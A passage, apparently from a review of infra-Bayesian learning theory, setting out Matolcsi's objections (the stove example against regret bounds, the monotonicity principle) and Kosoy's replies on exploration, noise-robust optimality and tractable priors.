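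One remedy would be to add laws stating that events unrelated to the stove are not too bad on average. Matolcsi replies that such a law must specify a period to average over. A world with longer and longer runs of good and bad luck violates any law with a fixed period. If the period is the agent's whole life, the class can no longer be learned in the usual sense. The class could then include a law under which the stove burns the agent for half its life and then turns things to gold, and the agent could test this only by spending half its life touching the stove.

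He concludes that the guarantees proved so far are "pretty weak", but that they improve on classical theory and might lead to further progress. He doubts that a class of laws detailed enough for good performance would fit inside a realistic agent.

In *Infra-Bayesianism naturally leads to the monotonicity principle* (2023), Matolcsi raises an objection that would remain even if the theory passed all five tests. Under certain additional assumptions, an infra-Bayesian agent must act as if no event had negative value. This conflicts with the common view that it is bad to create people who suffer, and Matolcsi considers it a significant flaw.

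### Kosoy's replies

In the comments on Matolcsi's exposition, Kosoy argued that the agent in the stove example is exploring, as early chemists did when they played with substances and eventually discovered fertilizers and medicines. Matolcsi answered that his agent has already burned its hand many times and has only had some good luck elsewhere. Kosoy conceded that the regret bound does not rule out this behaviour, but she expects a natural algorithm with such a bound to touch the stove only if some plausible hypothesis made it worthwhile.

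She also looked for a stronger condition that would exclude the behaviour. One idea was to require the agent to converge to a policy that remains optimal when a little noise is added to the true law. She then noticed that an environment can satisfy two laws at once, one more specific than the other, and that there may be no single policy that is optimal for both. She tentatively concluded that an agent with a rich prior can never be sure that touching the stove has no hidden benefit, so it has to keep exploring.

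Kosoy may be right about how a sensible algorithm would behave, but passing the misfit test requires a proof. The bad policy satisfies the regret bound, and nobody has found a suitable condition that excludes it.

Kosoy also defended the assumption that a rich and tractable prior exists. She argues that a time-limited Solomonoff prior almost works, since it would be usable in a world where computers could quickly solve every problem in PSPACE. It fails in ours only because some problems seem to be hard on average, a conjecture similar to P ≠ NP. She thinks this reason is complicated and might easily not apply to some variation of the prior. But the hardness results still hold for many variations, including those that replace programs with logical formulae or finite automata, so a successful variation would need more than a minor change.

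Her other argument is based on the success of deep learning. It could become the kind of claim that the prediction test requires, but at present no experiment could refute it, because nobody has specified the prior and so nobody can use it to derive which tasks a network should fail to learn.
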